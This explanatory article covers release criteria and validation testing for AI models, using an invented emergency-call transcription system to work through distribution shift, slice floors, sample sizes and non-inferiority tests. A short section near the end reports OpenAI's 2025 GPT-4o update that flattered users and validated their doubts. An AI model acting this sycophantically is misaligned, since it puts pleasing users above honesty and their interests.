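# Release criteria for AI models: matching validation tests to the conditions of real use

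## What a release criterion is and how tests can differ from use

A release criterion is a condition, set before testing, that an AI model must meet before anyone puts it into use. A hospital might refuse to install a tumour detector that misses more than one in twenty known tumours. A software company might hold back a new chatbot version that fails too many safety prompts. Engineers in older fields use such conditions routinely, but they are harder to write for machine learning because a training algorithm derives a model's behaviour from examples, not from written rules. Developers judge the model by running it on other examples and counting the errors. How far anyone can trust that count depends on how closely the test examples resemble the cases the model will handle in use.

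Test conditions can differ greatly from those of real use. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. It performed well on data from the hospital where its makers had trained it, but the same model performed significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

European law will soon make release criteria compulsory for some systems. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to test them before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*, text as of July 2026). The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives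 no numbers. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found no standard, guideline or court ruling that said what level is appropriate.

### The parts of a release criterion

In an invented example, a city's emergency service wants software that turns calls into text for its dispatchers. Its release criterion is that the software must transcribe at least 93% of calls correctly, on recordings that the supplier kept out of training, and that if it falls short, the supplier must improve it and test it again. This specifies the quantity measured (the share of calls transcribed correctly), the data or environment (the held-out recordings), the threshold (93%) and the consequence of failure. It omits the fifth part of a full criterion, which is the confidence required in the result.

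A criterion can be meaningless if it measures the wrong quantity. Uberti-Bona Marin's group give the example of a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as high. Recall, the share of real melanomas that the app finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real, measure the two kinds of error separately. Developers often merge them into a single figure, which is convenient but makes it hard for an outside auditor to tell which error the developer chose to tolerate. The emergency-call criterion has a similar flaw, because it counts a call with a wrong street number and a call with a wrong greeting as equal failures.

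The score a model needs for release depends on how it will be used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma detector has to outperform dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, but that a lower score may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. The same model with the same score can therefore deserve release for one use and not for another. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) points out that a release gate may clear a bad model or reject a good one, and that the common rule "every test must pass" guards only against clearing a bad one.

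A measured score can differ from the true one, so a release criterion may state how confident a company must be that the true score meets the threshold. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a method for deciding when a company may let AI agents handle cases. Under this method, a system passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence range for its score clears the threshold.

In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a model that misses its criteria goes back to an earlier stage, either to collect more data or to train again. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a working gate for applications built on language models. The gate scores each new version on five measures, and a bad result leads to a "hold" or a "rollback" and to new questions in the test bank. One of its thresholds is a safety pass rate of at least 95%, which the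 paper describes as near-zero tolerance, although a version can fail one safety test in twenty and still meet it.

Many organisations write down much less than this. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) examined a public-sector machine-learning project and found no shared numerical threshold for accepting the model's classifications. The project's documents contained 61 criteria, most of them technical metrics and checks that the software ran. The judgements that decided acceptance came out mainly in interviews.

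### Verification and validation

A model can meet every part of a well-written criterion and still be the wrong model to release. Systems engineers distinguish between verification and validation. In NASA's handbook, verification shows that a product complies with its written requirements, while validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment, with typical users and under realistic or simulated conditions.

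Verifying the emergency-call software means running it on the agreed recordings and comparing the score with 93%. Validating it means finding out whether dispatchers in this city, reading its transcripts during a night shift, send ambulances to the right addresses. The term is confusing because machine-learning developers use "validation" to mean the repeated checks by which they tune a model during training. In engineering, as Ashmore and colleagues note, it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A team can therefore report excellent validation results in the machine-learning sense without having assessed whether the system meets those needs.

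Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two sound studies do not automatically support a sound conclusion when combined. They have to match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or someone has to supply separate evidence to connect them. In the emergency call example, the test and the planned use can differ in all five ways. The test measured the software alone, while the city will use the software with a dispatcher (object). The callers on the recordings may differ from the city's callers (population), and so may the phone lines (conditions). A correct transcript does not guarantee a correct dispatch (outcome), and next year's calls may differ from last year's (period).

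Newer and more elaborate tests can also differ from real use. Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, now include simulated users and working websites. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) observes that the tasks, tools and permissions in these benchmarks may not match those of a particular product, so developers have to establish that the results apply to their own.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

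Statistics offers a compact way to describe a mismatch of population or conditions. Write x for an input, such as a recorded call, and y for its label, the correct answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of input and label. A model f has an accuracy only relative to such a distribution:

accuracy of f under P = the probability, when (x, y) comes from P, that f(x) = y.

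If the test data come from a source distribution P_S and the cases in real use from a target distribution P_T, the same model has two accuracies, and the test measures the one under P_S. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. To sort the differences, statisticians split the joint distribution into factors, which they can do in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y).

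P(y | x) is the probability of label y given input x, and P(x | y) is the probability of input x given label y.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs a model receives, P(x), while the probability of each label for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

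In label shift, the frequency of each label, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, flu causes the same fever and cough in flu season as in summer, but many more of a doctor's patients have it. A program that learned the summer proportions will underestimate how likely a patient is to have flu.

Concept shift means that P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same, so identical inputs now have different correct answers. In the textbook's example, the name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so the same picture of one has different correct captions in different regions. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to detect because the inputs alone show no change. The remedy is usually to collect new labels.

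Shifts between test conditions and real use have many causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers expected, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain. Sometimes the model's own decisions cause the shift. In a textbook example, a bank notices that borrowers who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans, so it starts lending based on footwear, and soon every applicant wears Oxfords.

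Real cases rarely fit just one definition. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes shifts in several factors at once as "more common than not" in medicine. A second hospital may have older patients, different scanners and its own rules for recording a diagnosis. The three definitions are still useful because a method that corrects one kind of shift can fail on another.

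### Why a random split cannot reveal a shift

Developers commonly obtain held-out data by shuffling their examples and setting some aside. The training and test sets are then both samples from the same distribution P_S, so the test score estimates accuracy under P_S. Ten times as many test examples would make that estimate more precise but add nothing about the target distribution P_T. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) argue in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that developers of safety-critical products such as automated cars know that their training and test data resemble each other, but only assume that either resembles the data in operation.

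To detect a difference between test conditions and real use, testers have to split the data by the factor that differs, such as time. *Aeolus* (2025), which presents a collection of flight records, trained models to predict delays and tested them on both a random split and a split by date. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen delayed flight above a randomly chosen punctual one; guessing gives 0.5. Scores were 0.057 higher on the random split on average, which is a large share of the models' margin over guessing. One model, AutoInt, scored 0.671 on the random split and 0.623 on the split by date. An industrial case study, *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025), found a similar dependence on time in data that looked like an ordinary table, and recommends keeping at least the most recent records for testing.

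The gap can be far wider. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) compared three ways of dividing sensor data. Median precision was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 across devices and 0.532 across people. The random split also did not help to choose between models, because among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on it, those with higher scores tended to do worse across devices and across people. The study keeps the random split only as a declared upper bound on what a model can achieve with the given data.

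Part of such a gap comes from leakage rather than shift. When a random split puts one person's recordings in both the training and test sets, a model can score higher by recognising the person. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly point out that splitting melanoma images by patient gives a better idea of performance on new patients than splitting them by image. Splitting by person, device or date prevents leakage, but it exposes only the shifts that the existing data contain. If a supplier splits one city's recordings by month or phone network, the test set will still include no calls from anywhere else.

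### Slices and the emergency-call example

The supplier tested the emergency-call software on a random sample of its own recordings, 90% of them in English and 10% in Spanish. The software transcribed 96% of the English calls correctly and 80% of the Spanish ones. The calls in each language form a slice, which is a part of the test data that shares a property. The overall score is the average of the slice scores, weighted by slice size. In the city that wants to buy the software, 40% of calls are in Spanish.

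| Where | Calculation | Score | Against the 93% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 10% Spanish | 0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 80% | 94.4% | passes |
| City, 40% Spanish | 0.60 × 96% + 0.40 × 80% | 89.6% | fails |

The software's accuracy in each language is unchanged, but it now gets 104 of every thousand calls wrong instead of the 56 expected from the test, and 80 of the 104 are in Spanish. The score in per cent is 96 − 16s, where s is the fraction of calls in Spanish, so it drops below 93 once Spanish calls exceed 18.75% of the total. A city with a higher share than that should reject the system even though it passed its test.

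This is a covariate shift because the mix of inputs changed while the correct transcript of any given recording did not. The calculation is a simple case of importance weighting, which Dive into Deep Learning presents as a correction for covariate shift. It weights each test example by P_T(x)/P_S(x), the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the test data. An English call gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and a Spanish call gets 0.4/0.1, or 4. The city can compute these weights from a count of its calls by language, without transcribing them.

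Reweighting fails when the test data contain no examples of a type of call. Suppose 5% of the city's calls are in Vietnamese, 40% in Spanish and 55% in English. The weight for Vietnamese calls would be 0.05 divided by zero, so the supplier can say only that the overall score is between 84.8% and 89.8%.

Reweighting also assumes that the cases within each slice resemble those in the test. If the city's Spanish speakers have a different accent from those on the recordings, or call over worse phone lines, the 80% figure no longer holds and reweighting can't correct it. Butler and colleagues construct a similar case in a hospital. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, works where its makers developed it but fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs differ and reweight the data, with little effect. They then find that the second hospital uses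 different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the solution is to calibrate the measurements.

A release criterion can also set requirements for individual slices. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that developers specify the make-up of the test data in advance and set a required performance for each condition. In their illustration for a driving system, 40% of the test images show fine weather by day and 10% show rain at night. The system must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each at night. A 93% requirement for each language would have stopped the emergency-call software before it reached any city. But someone has to think of testing by language first, and the number of slices grows quickly. Uberti-Bona Marin's group observe that, for skin images, combining sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis already requires either a very large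 data set or a compromise. When nobody has identified the important groups, Saria and Subbaswamy suggest clustering the data to find regions with few examples.

### Four views of what should justify a release

People disagree about what evidence should decide whether the city installs the software. Some would publish a fixed pass mark on held-out data, apply the same test to everyone, and change the test set if it is a bad one. Others would first write down what the software is for, who will use it, on whom and under what conditions, and then derive the tests from that. Engineers working on automated driving do this when they list the conditions in which a vehicle must work, called its operational design domain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) asks for something similar, an "evaluation contract" that must define the deployment distribution and the scope of any claim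 about performance. Supporters of simulation would generate calls with the accents, bad lines and panicking callers that the recordings lack. Others distrust any single test and would weigh all the evidence together, often in a structured argument called a safety case, and release the software in stages, perhaps to one dispatch desk before the rest.

These views differ on four questions. Do test results carry over to real use? Do simulation and existing data miss regions, languages and conditions? Can anyone test a model against a purpose if the model is general-purpose, such as a large language model released for uses its developer never listed? How strict should the criteria be, and who decides?

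## The case for fixed pass marks on held-out data

The main argument for a fixed pass mark is that people agree on it before they know whose launch it will delay. Suppose the emergency-call software scores 92.6% a week before its delivery date. If nobody set the pass mark at 93% beforehand, someone will argue that 92.6% is close enough, and everyone involved will already know which answer suits them.

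Dropbox adopted fixed marks after trying to do without them. In *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025) recall that while the company was building its AI search assistant, product managers and engineers each judged answers by their own "mental scoreboard", and faults reached the live product. Changing one word of an instruction could sharply reduce the accuracy of the assistant's citations. With a fixed mark, developers also know when they may stop. In *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria*, Shrestha (2025), a consultant on medical software, compares the mark to the specification a client gives an engineering firm, which could otherwise refine its work indefinitely. Shrestha analysed public summaries of 784 AI devices that the US regulator had cleared. Makers propose their own marks for these devices. The median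 mark for sensitivity (also called recall) was 0.80, and the median observed value was about 0.90.

Fixed pass marks are also practical for large numbers of models. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports more than 20,000 training jobs a month, with many models retrained daily or weekly. No committee could deliberate over each of them, but a computer can compare their scores with the pass marks in minutes.

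Running the same test every time also lets developers compare versions. Xu, Flores and Jain (2026), in *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)*, describe replacing the language model behind a food-ordering assistant. The team's standard test runs 50 scripted scenarios, usually eight times each. When the team tried the new model, scores dropped sharply. The new model formatted some inputs to the assistant's software tools differently, and it didn't interpret instructions tuned to the old model in the same way. After small repairs, the scores returned to their former level, and the switch cut response delays by 35%.

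### How a release gate works

A release gate is an automated step that checks each new version against the release criteria and blocks it if it fails. Suppose the supplier wants to replace version 1 of its software with version 2. The gate runs both on the same 1,000 held-out calls. Version 2 must first meet an absolute floor by transcribing at least 93% of the calls correctly. It must then score no more than one percentage point below version 1. Finally, it must meet the floor for each slice, here 93% for both English and Spanish. If version 2 fails any check, or a result is missing, the gate blocks it and version 1 stays in use.

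If the floor is the only test, a product could pass even when its accuracy falls from 97% to 93% in one release. A comparison with the previous release would catch that drop, but it could still let a product lose a point at every release, which the floor would eventually stop.

*The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, sets out 28 tests of whether a machine-learning system is ready for use. One requires an automated system to approve or reject every trained model before it reaches users. Another sets limits for slices (subsets of the data), for example that the error rate must be below 5% and must have changed by less than 1% since the last release. A team earns half a point for a test it runs by hand and a full point for one it automates. Its final score is the lowest of its totals in four areas (data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring), so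 good work in one area cannot offset neglect in another. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was in use at more than 80% of them. One team realised during its interview that it had no way of noticing poor predictions confined to a single country.

Recent gates set more specific limits. At Dropbox, each proposed change to the assistant triggers about 150 test queries. The change is blocked if a citation is missing, if the slowest 5% of queries take more than five seconds, or if the score falls below 0.85 on a measure that combines precision and recall for the documents retrieved. The team records tone and formatting but does not block changes because of them. NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates*, the manual for a tool that compares model versions, gives a sample policy that blocks release if a score drops by more than one point on a critical benchmark or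 1.5 points on a supporting one, or if a benchmark result is missing. The policy adds a relative limit for benchmarks with low scores, because losing one point matters far more at 10% than at 80%.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes a gate that promotes a version that meets every mark, holds one that narrowly misses for engineers to examine, and rejects one that falls below a critical line. The paper suggests setting that line at 70% of the mark. With the paper's own 95% mark for safety tests, the line would be 66.5%, so a version that failed almost a third of its safety tests would be held for review instead of rejected.

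In a project that grew out of work with one of the world's five largest banks, Claude Sonnet scored 81.3% for numerical accuracy on 150 finance questions and failed, because the pass mark was 85% (De Jesus, 2026). De Jesus argues that a failure at this stage leads only to an investigation, whereas a wrong figure in a client's report would be a reportable incident.

### How many test cases a mark needs

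The emergency-call software scored 94.4% on a sample of calls, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different score. For a score p on n independent calls, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). A one-sided 95% lower limit lies 1.645 standard errors below the score:

1,000 calls: 94.4 − 1.645 × 0.73 = 93.2%

500 calls: 94.4 − 1.645 × 1.03 = 92.7%

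If the gate requires the lower limit to exceed 93%, the software passes on 1,000 calls but fails with the same score on 500. Software whose true accuracy is below 93% will pass at most about 5% of the time. But the gate also often fails good software. On 1,000 calls it requires at least 943 correct transcripts, so software with a true accuracy of 94.4%, which averages 944, would fail about four times in ten.

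Slices have far fewer cases. The 1,000 calls include only 100 in Spanish, so the 80% score on those calls has a standard error of four points and a two-sided 95% range of about 72% to 88%. Narrowing that range to two points either side of the score would take about 1,540 Spanish calls. The uncertainty does not matter here because even 88% is well below the mark. But if the software scored 95% on 100 calls in a third language, the lower limit would be 91.4%, and the supplier could not show that the software met the mark.

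The finance test has a similar problem. A system with a true accuracy of 85% would score 81.3% or lower on 150 questions about one time in eight, so the result does not prove that the model was below the mark. Blocking it was still reasonable if the burden of proof is on those who want to release it. The software blog Barking Iguana suggests matching the consequence of a failure to the size of the test. Failing a 30-example test might stop a programmer from merging a change, while failing a 400-example test could stop a release.

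All these limits cover only the luck of sampling, not any difference between the supplier's callers and the city's.

Some errors should almost never happen, such as a transcript that sends an ambulance to the wrong address. For these the criterion may be a failure rate below some small number p, and the strictest test is a run with no failures at all. If the true rate were p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need this chance to be 5% or less:

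(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

If software fails on a fraction p of calls, the chance that it gets through n independent calls without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Keeping that chance to 5% or less requires n to be at least about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 calls without a failure, and showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Even software with half the permitted failure rate would fail at least once in 3,000 calls 78% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the number of calls required to about 4.7/p.

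### Comparing a new version with the old one

If a company wants a new version because it is faster or cheaper, it only has to show that the new version is not much less accurate. The largest loss of accuracy it will accept is called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and both versions transcribe the same 1,000 calls. The new version gets 30 calls wrong that the old version got right, and 24 right that the old version got wrong. The net loss is six calls, or 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.73 points. The one-sided 95% limits on the true change are a loss of 1.8 points and a gain of 0.6.

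*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares three rules that a gate might apply to such a result. Version 2 passes a point-estimate rule because its measured loss of 0.6 points is within the margin. It also passes a "no detected harm" rule, which blocks a version only when the data show that the loss exceeds the margin. A non-inferiority test requires the data to show that the loss is smaller than the margin, and version 2 fails it because a loss of 1.8 points is still plausible.

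The no-detected-harm rule is, perversely, easier to pass with less data. Zhang and colleagues work out a case in which a new version is truly 20 points worse, the margin is five points and the standard error is ten. The no-detected-harm rule releases the new version 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority test.

Release tests in practice are often looser than a non-inferiority test. Xu and colleagues released DoorDash's new model once its scores matched the old model's "within the noise of the harness", but they name no margin, and noisier tests would make such a match easier to achieve. Monitoring after the release showed no loss of quality. NVIDIA counts a model as passing if its measured drop in score is within the allowance, and requires at least ten paired test items. Its sample policy allows a one-point drop on AIME 2025, a mathematics test of 30 problems.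 If the model attempts each problem once, one more wrong answer lowers the score by 3.3 points.

Stricter rules delay or block more harmless changes. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a statistical gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. When a new version was exactly as good as the old one, the gate still blocked or sent to review between 24% and 49% of candidates. Zhang and colleagues tested a gate on small networks that read handwritten digits. With only 35 to 37 test images for each digit and a margin of three points, the gate rejected every candidate, including some that averaged about 95.7% accuracy against 94.8% for the existing model.

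Margins can also add up. If each release may score one point lower than the last, ten releases may lose ten points. An absolute floor limits the total loss. So does comparing every release with one fixed version, which is one of the remedies Zhang and colleagues list.

### Slice floors and false failures

A pass mark for each language would have blocked the release of the emergency-call software. Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, recommends checking accuracy on subgroups of the data before every release, because a model with 94% accuracy overall may be only 61% accurate for the customers who bring in the revenue.

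Each minimum score set for a slice of the data gives a good model another chance to fail by bad luck. If the model has a 5% chance of failing on each of 20 independent slices, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of failing on at least one.

One response is to tolerate a few failures, which suits tests that are all noisy measurements of one underlying quality. In the model that *The Price of Correlated Tests* analyses, requiring 15 passes out of 20 independent tests keeps nearly every good candidate and still ensures that 99% of those cleared are good. The paper excludes requirements that are mandatory in their own right. A minimum score for Spanish callers is one such requirement, because a city cannot ignore a failure in Spanish on the grounds that 19 other languages passed.

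Real tests also tend to make the same errors. If the hidden scores behind the test results have a correlation of 0.3, 56% of good candidates pass all 20 tests, compared with 36% if the tests are independent. Bad candidates benefit far more, because a flaw that escapes one test often escapes similar ones. When there are 100 bad candidates for every good one, a gate that requires candidates to pass every test needs eight tests to reach 99% reliability if the tests are independent, but 74 if the correlation is 0.3.

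Another response is to require stronger evidence before failing a slice. Dividing the 5% by 20 gives each slice a 0.25% chance of a false failure, so a good model fails on at least one slice at most 5% of the time. But under a no-detected-harm rule, this also makes it easier for a bad slice to pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated a new version that was 2.2 points worse on one slice, with a margin of two points and 512 examples per slice. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each rule released that version.

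| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss within the margin | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| No detected harm, corrected for the number of slices | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority on every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The non-inferiority test needs no correction for the number of slices. A harmful version gets through only if it passes on the slice where it does harm, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are. But a good version also has to pass on every slice, so adding slices makes it more likely to fail by chance unless the supplier tests on more data. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for how many examples per slice are enough for a good version to pass four times in five. Going from one slice to 20 raises that number by about two-thirds, so the supplier needs about 33 times as many examples in total. This is a strong reason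 to choose a few important slices before testing.

### Reusing the test set

Under the emergency-call criterion, a supplier that falls short must improve its software and retest it. If it reuses the same recordings, the score gradually stops measuring accuracy on new calls, because developers keep the changes that raise the score and some raise it only by luck.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed, and tested each on the same number of examples with a 5% chance of a false pass. Releasing any candidate that passed let a harmful one through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates, which gave each test a 0.05% chance of a false pass, cut this to 3%.

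In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) used real and synthetic data to choose updates to prediction models by their validation scores, accepted every update that showed a gain, and then checked the accepted updates on data set aside from the start. Across five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates failed to improve on the old model. These false improvements made up 38% to 64% of updates with gains of half a point or less, but at most 4% of those with gains above two points. Sunaryono proposes choosing an update on one part of the data, judging it on another, and accepting it only if the lower limit of its gain exceeds a set minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection.

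Other remedies limit how often developers use the test set. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes software that calculates how many test examples a release condition needs and alerts the team when a test set has been used too many times. Zhang and colleagues let developers search freely on separate development data but submit only one finished candidate to the final test. If that candidate fails, the old version stays in use, and a repaired candidate needs new test data or a retesting plan fixed in advance. For the emergency-call supplier, this could mean paying people to transcribe another 1,000 calls after each failure.

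Some teams refresh their tests with failures from real use. Dropbox adds poorly answered live queries to its test data, and Pandey recommends turning every incident into new test cases. This keeps a known fault from returning, but a score of 93% is harder to reach on past failures than on a random sample of calls, and it no longer estimates accuracy in use. Comparisons between versions remain valid only if the team also runs the old version on the new test.

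### Failures that no test covered

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It released the update anyway, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

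The only warning came from people whose impressions were not held to a pass mark, and good test scores helped to outweigh it. A supporter of fixed marks can reply that OpenAI lacked the right test, and the company did start adding sycophancy tests to its release process. But it also committed to blocking launches on the basis of people's impressions, even when test scores are good.

A similar failure occurred at Anthropic in spring 2026, when three changes made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse. One was an instruction to write less, which the company withdrew after four days because it reduced the quality of the tool's code. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so the combined effect looked like general inconsistency. InfoQ (2026) reports that neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use of the tool caught any of the three.

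## The case for deriving tests from a purpose statement

A release gate can enforce only the tests someone has thought to write, and OpenAI's had no test for sycophancy. Engineers derive tests from a purpose statement, a written account of the planned use, to try to find such omissions before release.

The main argument for deriving tests from a purpose statement is that a score always applies to a particular population. The emergency-call software's score is 94.4% for the supplier's recordings and 89.6% for the city, and neither number describes the software better than the other. A team that tests on a random split has also chosen a population, its past customers, but by accident. If every test involves such a choice, the planned use should determine it, so the team needs to state that use first.

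*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* makes this argument about systems already in operation. It treats the domain as "part of the claim itself" rather than a qualification that can be added afterwards. Its main example is California's record of "disengagements", the times when a self-driving test car drops out of automated mode. Companies choose their own routes, vehicles and test strategies, so the counts, though accurate, can't be used to rank them. A firm that drives on quiet roads can report fewer disengagements than a firm with equally good software that drives downtown.

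The paper's remedy is an evaluation contract with five parts. For the emergency-call software, the city would first define the capability it cares about, such as getting the right address to the dispatcher. The second part is exposure, the number of calls over which the city counts errors. The third is the domain, which covers this city's callers, phone lines and hours. The fourth is capture, or how errors are found. A log of complaints would miss every mistake that a call taker corrected. The last is governance. The supplier holds the best data and has a stake in the result, so the contract must state who can see the recordings and who chooses the comparison.

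The proposal is conceptual and concerns comparisons drawn from operating data, not tests before release, but its reasoning also applies to release tests. In practice, if a city doesn't log its calls in a usable form from the first day, it may never recover the information it needs to check whether the tests were right.

### From purpose statement to tests

For the emergency-call software, the purpose statement might read: "The software shows the call taker a live transcript of each emergency call, and the dispatcher takes the address from the transcript. It covers calls to this city's emergency number in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, at any hour, from mobile and fixed phones. The call taker listens to every call and corrects the transcript."

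The engineers turn the purpose statement into a list of attributes, each with a range. Language has three values. Because people call from mobile phones at any hour, background noise ranges from a quiet bedroom to a roadside with a siren. Because it is an emergency number, callers may shout, cry or whisper. The statement does not mention accents, so someone has to infer them from who lives in the city.

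They then list hazards and foreseeable misuse. The worst hazard is sending an ambulance to the wrong address, which the original criterion did not count separately. One foreseeable misuse is a call taker handling two calls at once on a busy night and reading one without listening to it.

Hazards lead to requirements. Suppose the city decides that a wrong address may reach the dispatcher in at most 0.7% of calls. In a trial, call takers correct nine out of ten wrong addresses in ordinary calls, but only eight out of ten when the line is very noisy or the caller is distressed, because they mishear the same words as the software. The software may then get the address wrong in up to 7% of ordinary calls, where call takers miss one-tenth of its errors, and up to 3.5% of difficult ones, where they miss one-fifth. It must therefore get the address right in at least 93% of ordinary calls and 96.5%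 of difficult ones. The figure for ordinary calls is the same as the old mark, but it now applies to addresses and is derived from the city's limit.

Finally, the engineers choose test data and a pass mark for each attribute. If they test 400 calls per slice and want 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement, they can allow at most 19 errors where the requirement is 93%, and at most seven where it is 96.5%.

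| Attribute | Values in the city | Main hazard | Share the software may get wrong | Errors allowed in 400 test calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English, Spanish, Vietnamese | The average hides errors in one language | 7% | 19 for each language |
| Accent | Local, from elsewhere, second-language speaker | Misheard street names | 7% | 19 for each group |
| Ordinary line noise | Quiet room, street traffic | Missing words | 7% | 19 for each level |
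| Severe line noise | Siren or weak signal | Missing house numbers | 3.5% | 7 |
| Distress | Shouting, crying, whispering | Caller gives the address once, in pieces | 3.5% | 7 |
| Spanish and distress | Both at once | Caller switches language mid-sentence | 3.5% | 7 |

The last row is a combination, and testing combinations takes many more calls than testing single values. With three languages, three accent groups, three levels of noise and two states of the caller (calm or distressed), there are 54 combinations. Because each call has a value for every attribute, 1,200 well-chosen calls can include at least 400 for each value. Getting at least 400 for every pair of values takes 3,600 calls, and getting 400 for each of the 54 combinations takes 21,600. Engineers therefore have to decide which combinations matter. Kuwajima and colleagues note that the importance of an error depends on the setting.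 For example, missing a pedestrian may matter most on a city street by day, and missing a vehicle on a motorway at night. They also point to a catalogue of 1,469 known risks for computer vision, which a team can use as a checklist when it draws up its attributes.

The supplier has to exclude whatever it can't test. Suppose it finds only 60 Vietnamese recordings and the software gets 57 addresses right. That is 95%, but software that just meets the 93% requirement would do at least as well almost four times in ten, so the result shows very little. The supplier removes Vietnamese from the purpose statement, and the city sends those calls to a human without a transcript. This is safe, but one caller in 20 gets no benefit from the system. The supplier can restore Vietnamese once it has collected enough calls to test it.

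Kuwajima's group go further and treat the test data specification as the requirements specification. The customer would agree to it at the start, and the developer would then design the training data to meet that test.

### Changing "assists" to "replaces"

If the purpose statement said that the software replaces the call taker, nobody would correct its errors. The acceptable rate of wrong addresses would then fall to 0.7% of calls, a tenth of the previous allowance for ordinary calls. A perfect score on 400 test calls would no longer be enough, because showing an error rate below 0.7% with 95% confidence takes 427 error-free calls in each slice.

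The change also makes much of the old test data useless. In the recordings, a trained person asks the questions, calms the caller and has the address repeated. Software that asks its own questions will get different answers, so the supplier has to test it in conversation, with live or simulated callers. The supplier must also add new attributes to the list, such as child callers, silent calls and callers who hang up when they hear a machine, and new hazards, such as misjudging how urgent a call is.

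The trial of how well call takers correct the transcript is no longer needed. It is essential for the assisting version, because the 7% allowance depends on those corrections. If call takers came to trust the transcript and caught only half of its errors, the dispatcher would receive a wrong address on 3.5% of ordinary calls, five times the limit, even though the software had not changed.

The US Food and Drug Administration draws a similar distinction in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which places devices on a range from autonomous systems to aids that leave the decision to a clinician. For some devices, the main evidence is stand-alone performance, or whether the output matched the correct answer. For an aid, it may matter more whether the clinician does at least as well with the device as without it. In medical imaging, this usually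 means a reader study, in which clinicians interpret images with and without the software. Some devices may need both kinds of test.

### Operational design domains in driving and aviation

Vehicle engineers have the most practice in writing down the conditions a system is designed for. Under an international framework for automated vehicles, a manufacturer's operational design domain (ODD) should include at least the road types, geographic area, speed range and environmental conditions. ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing these domains.

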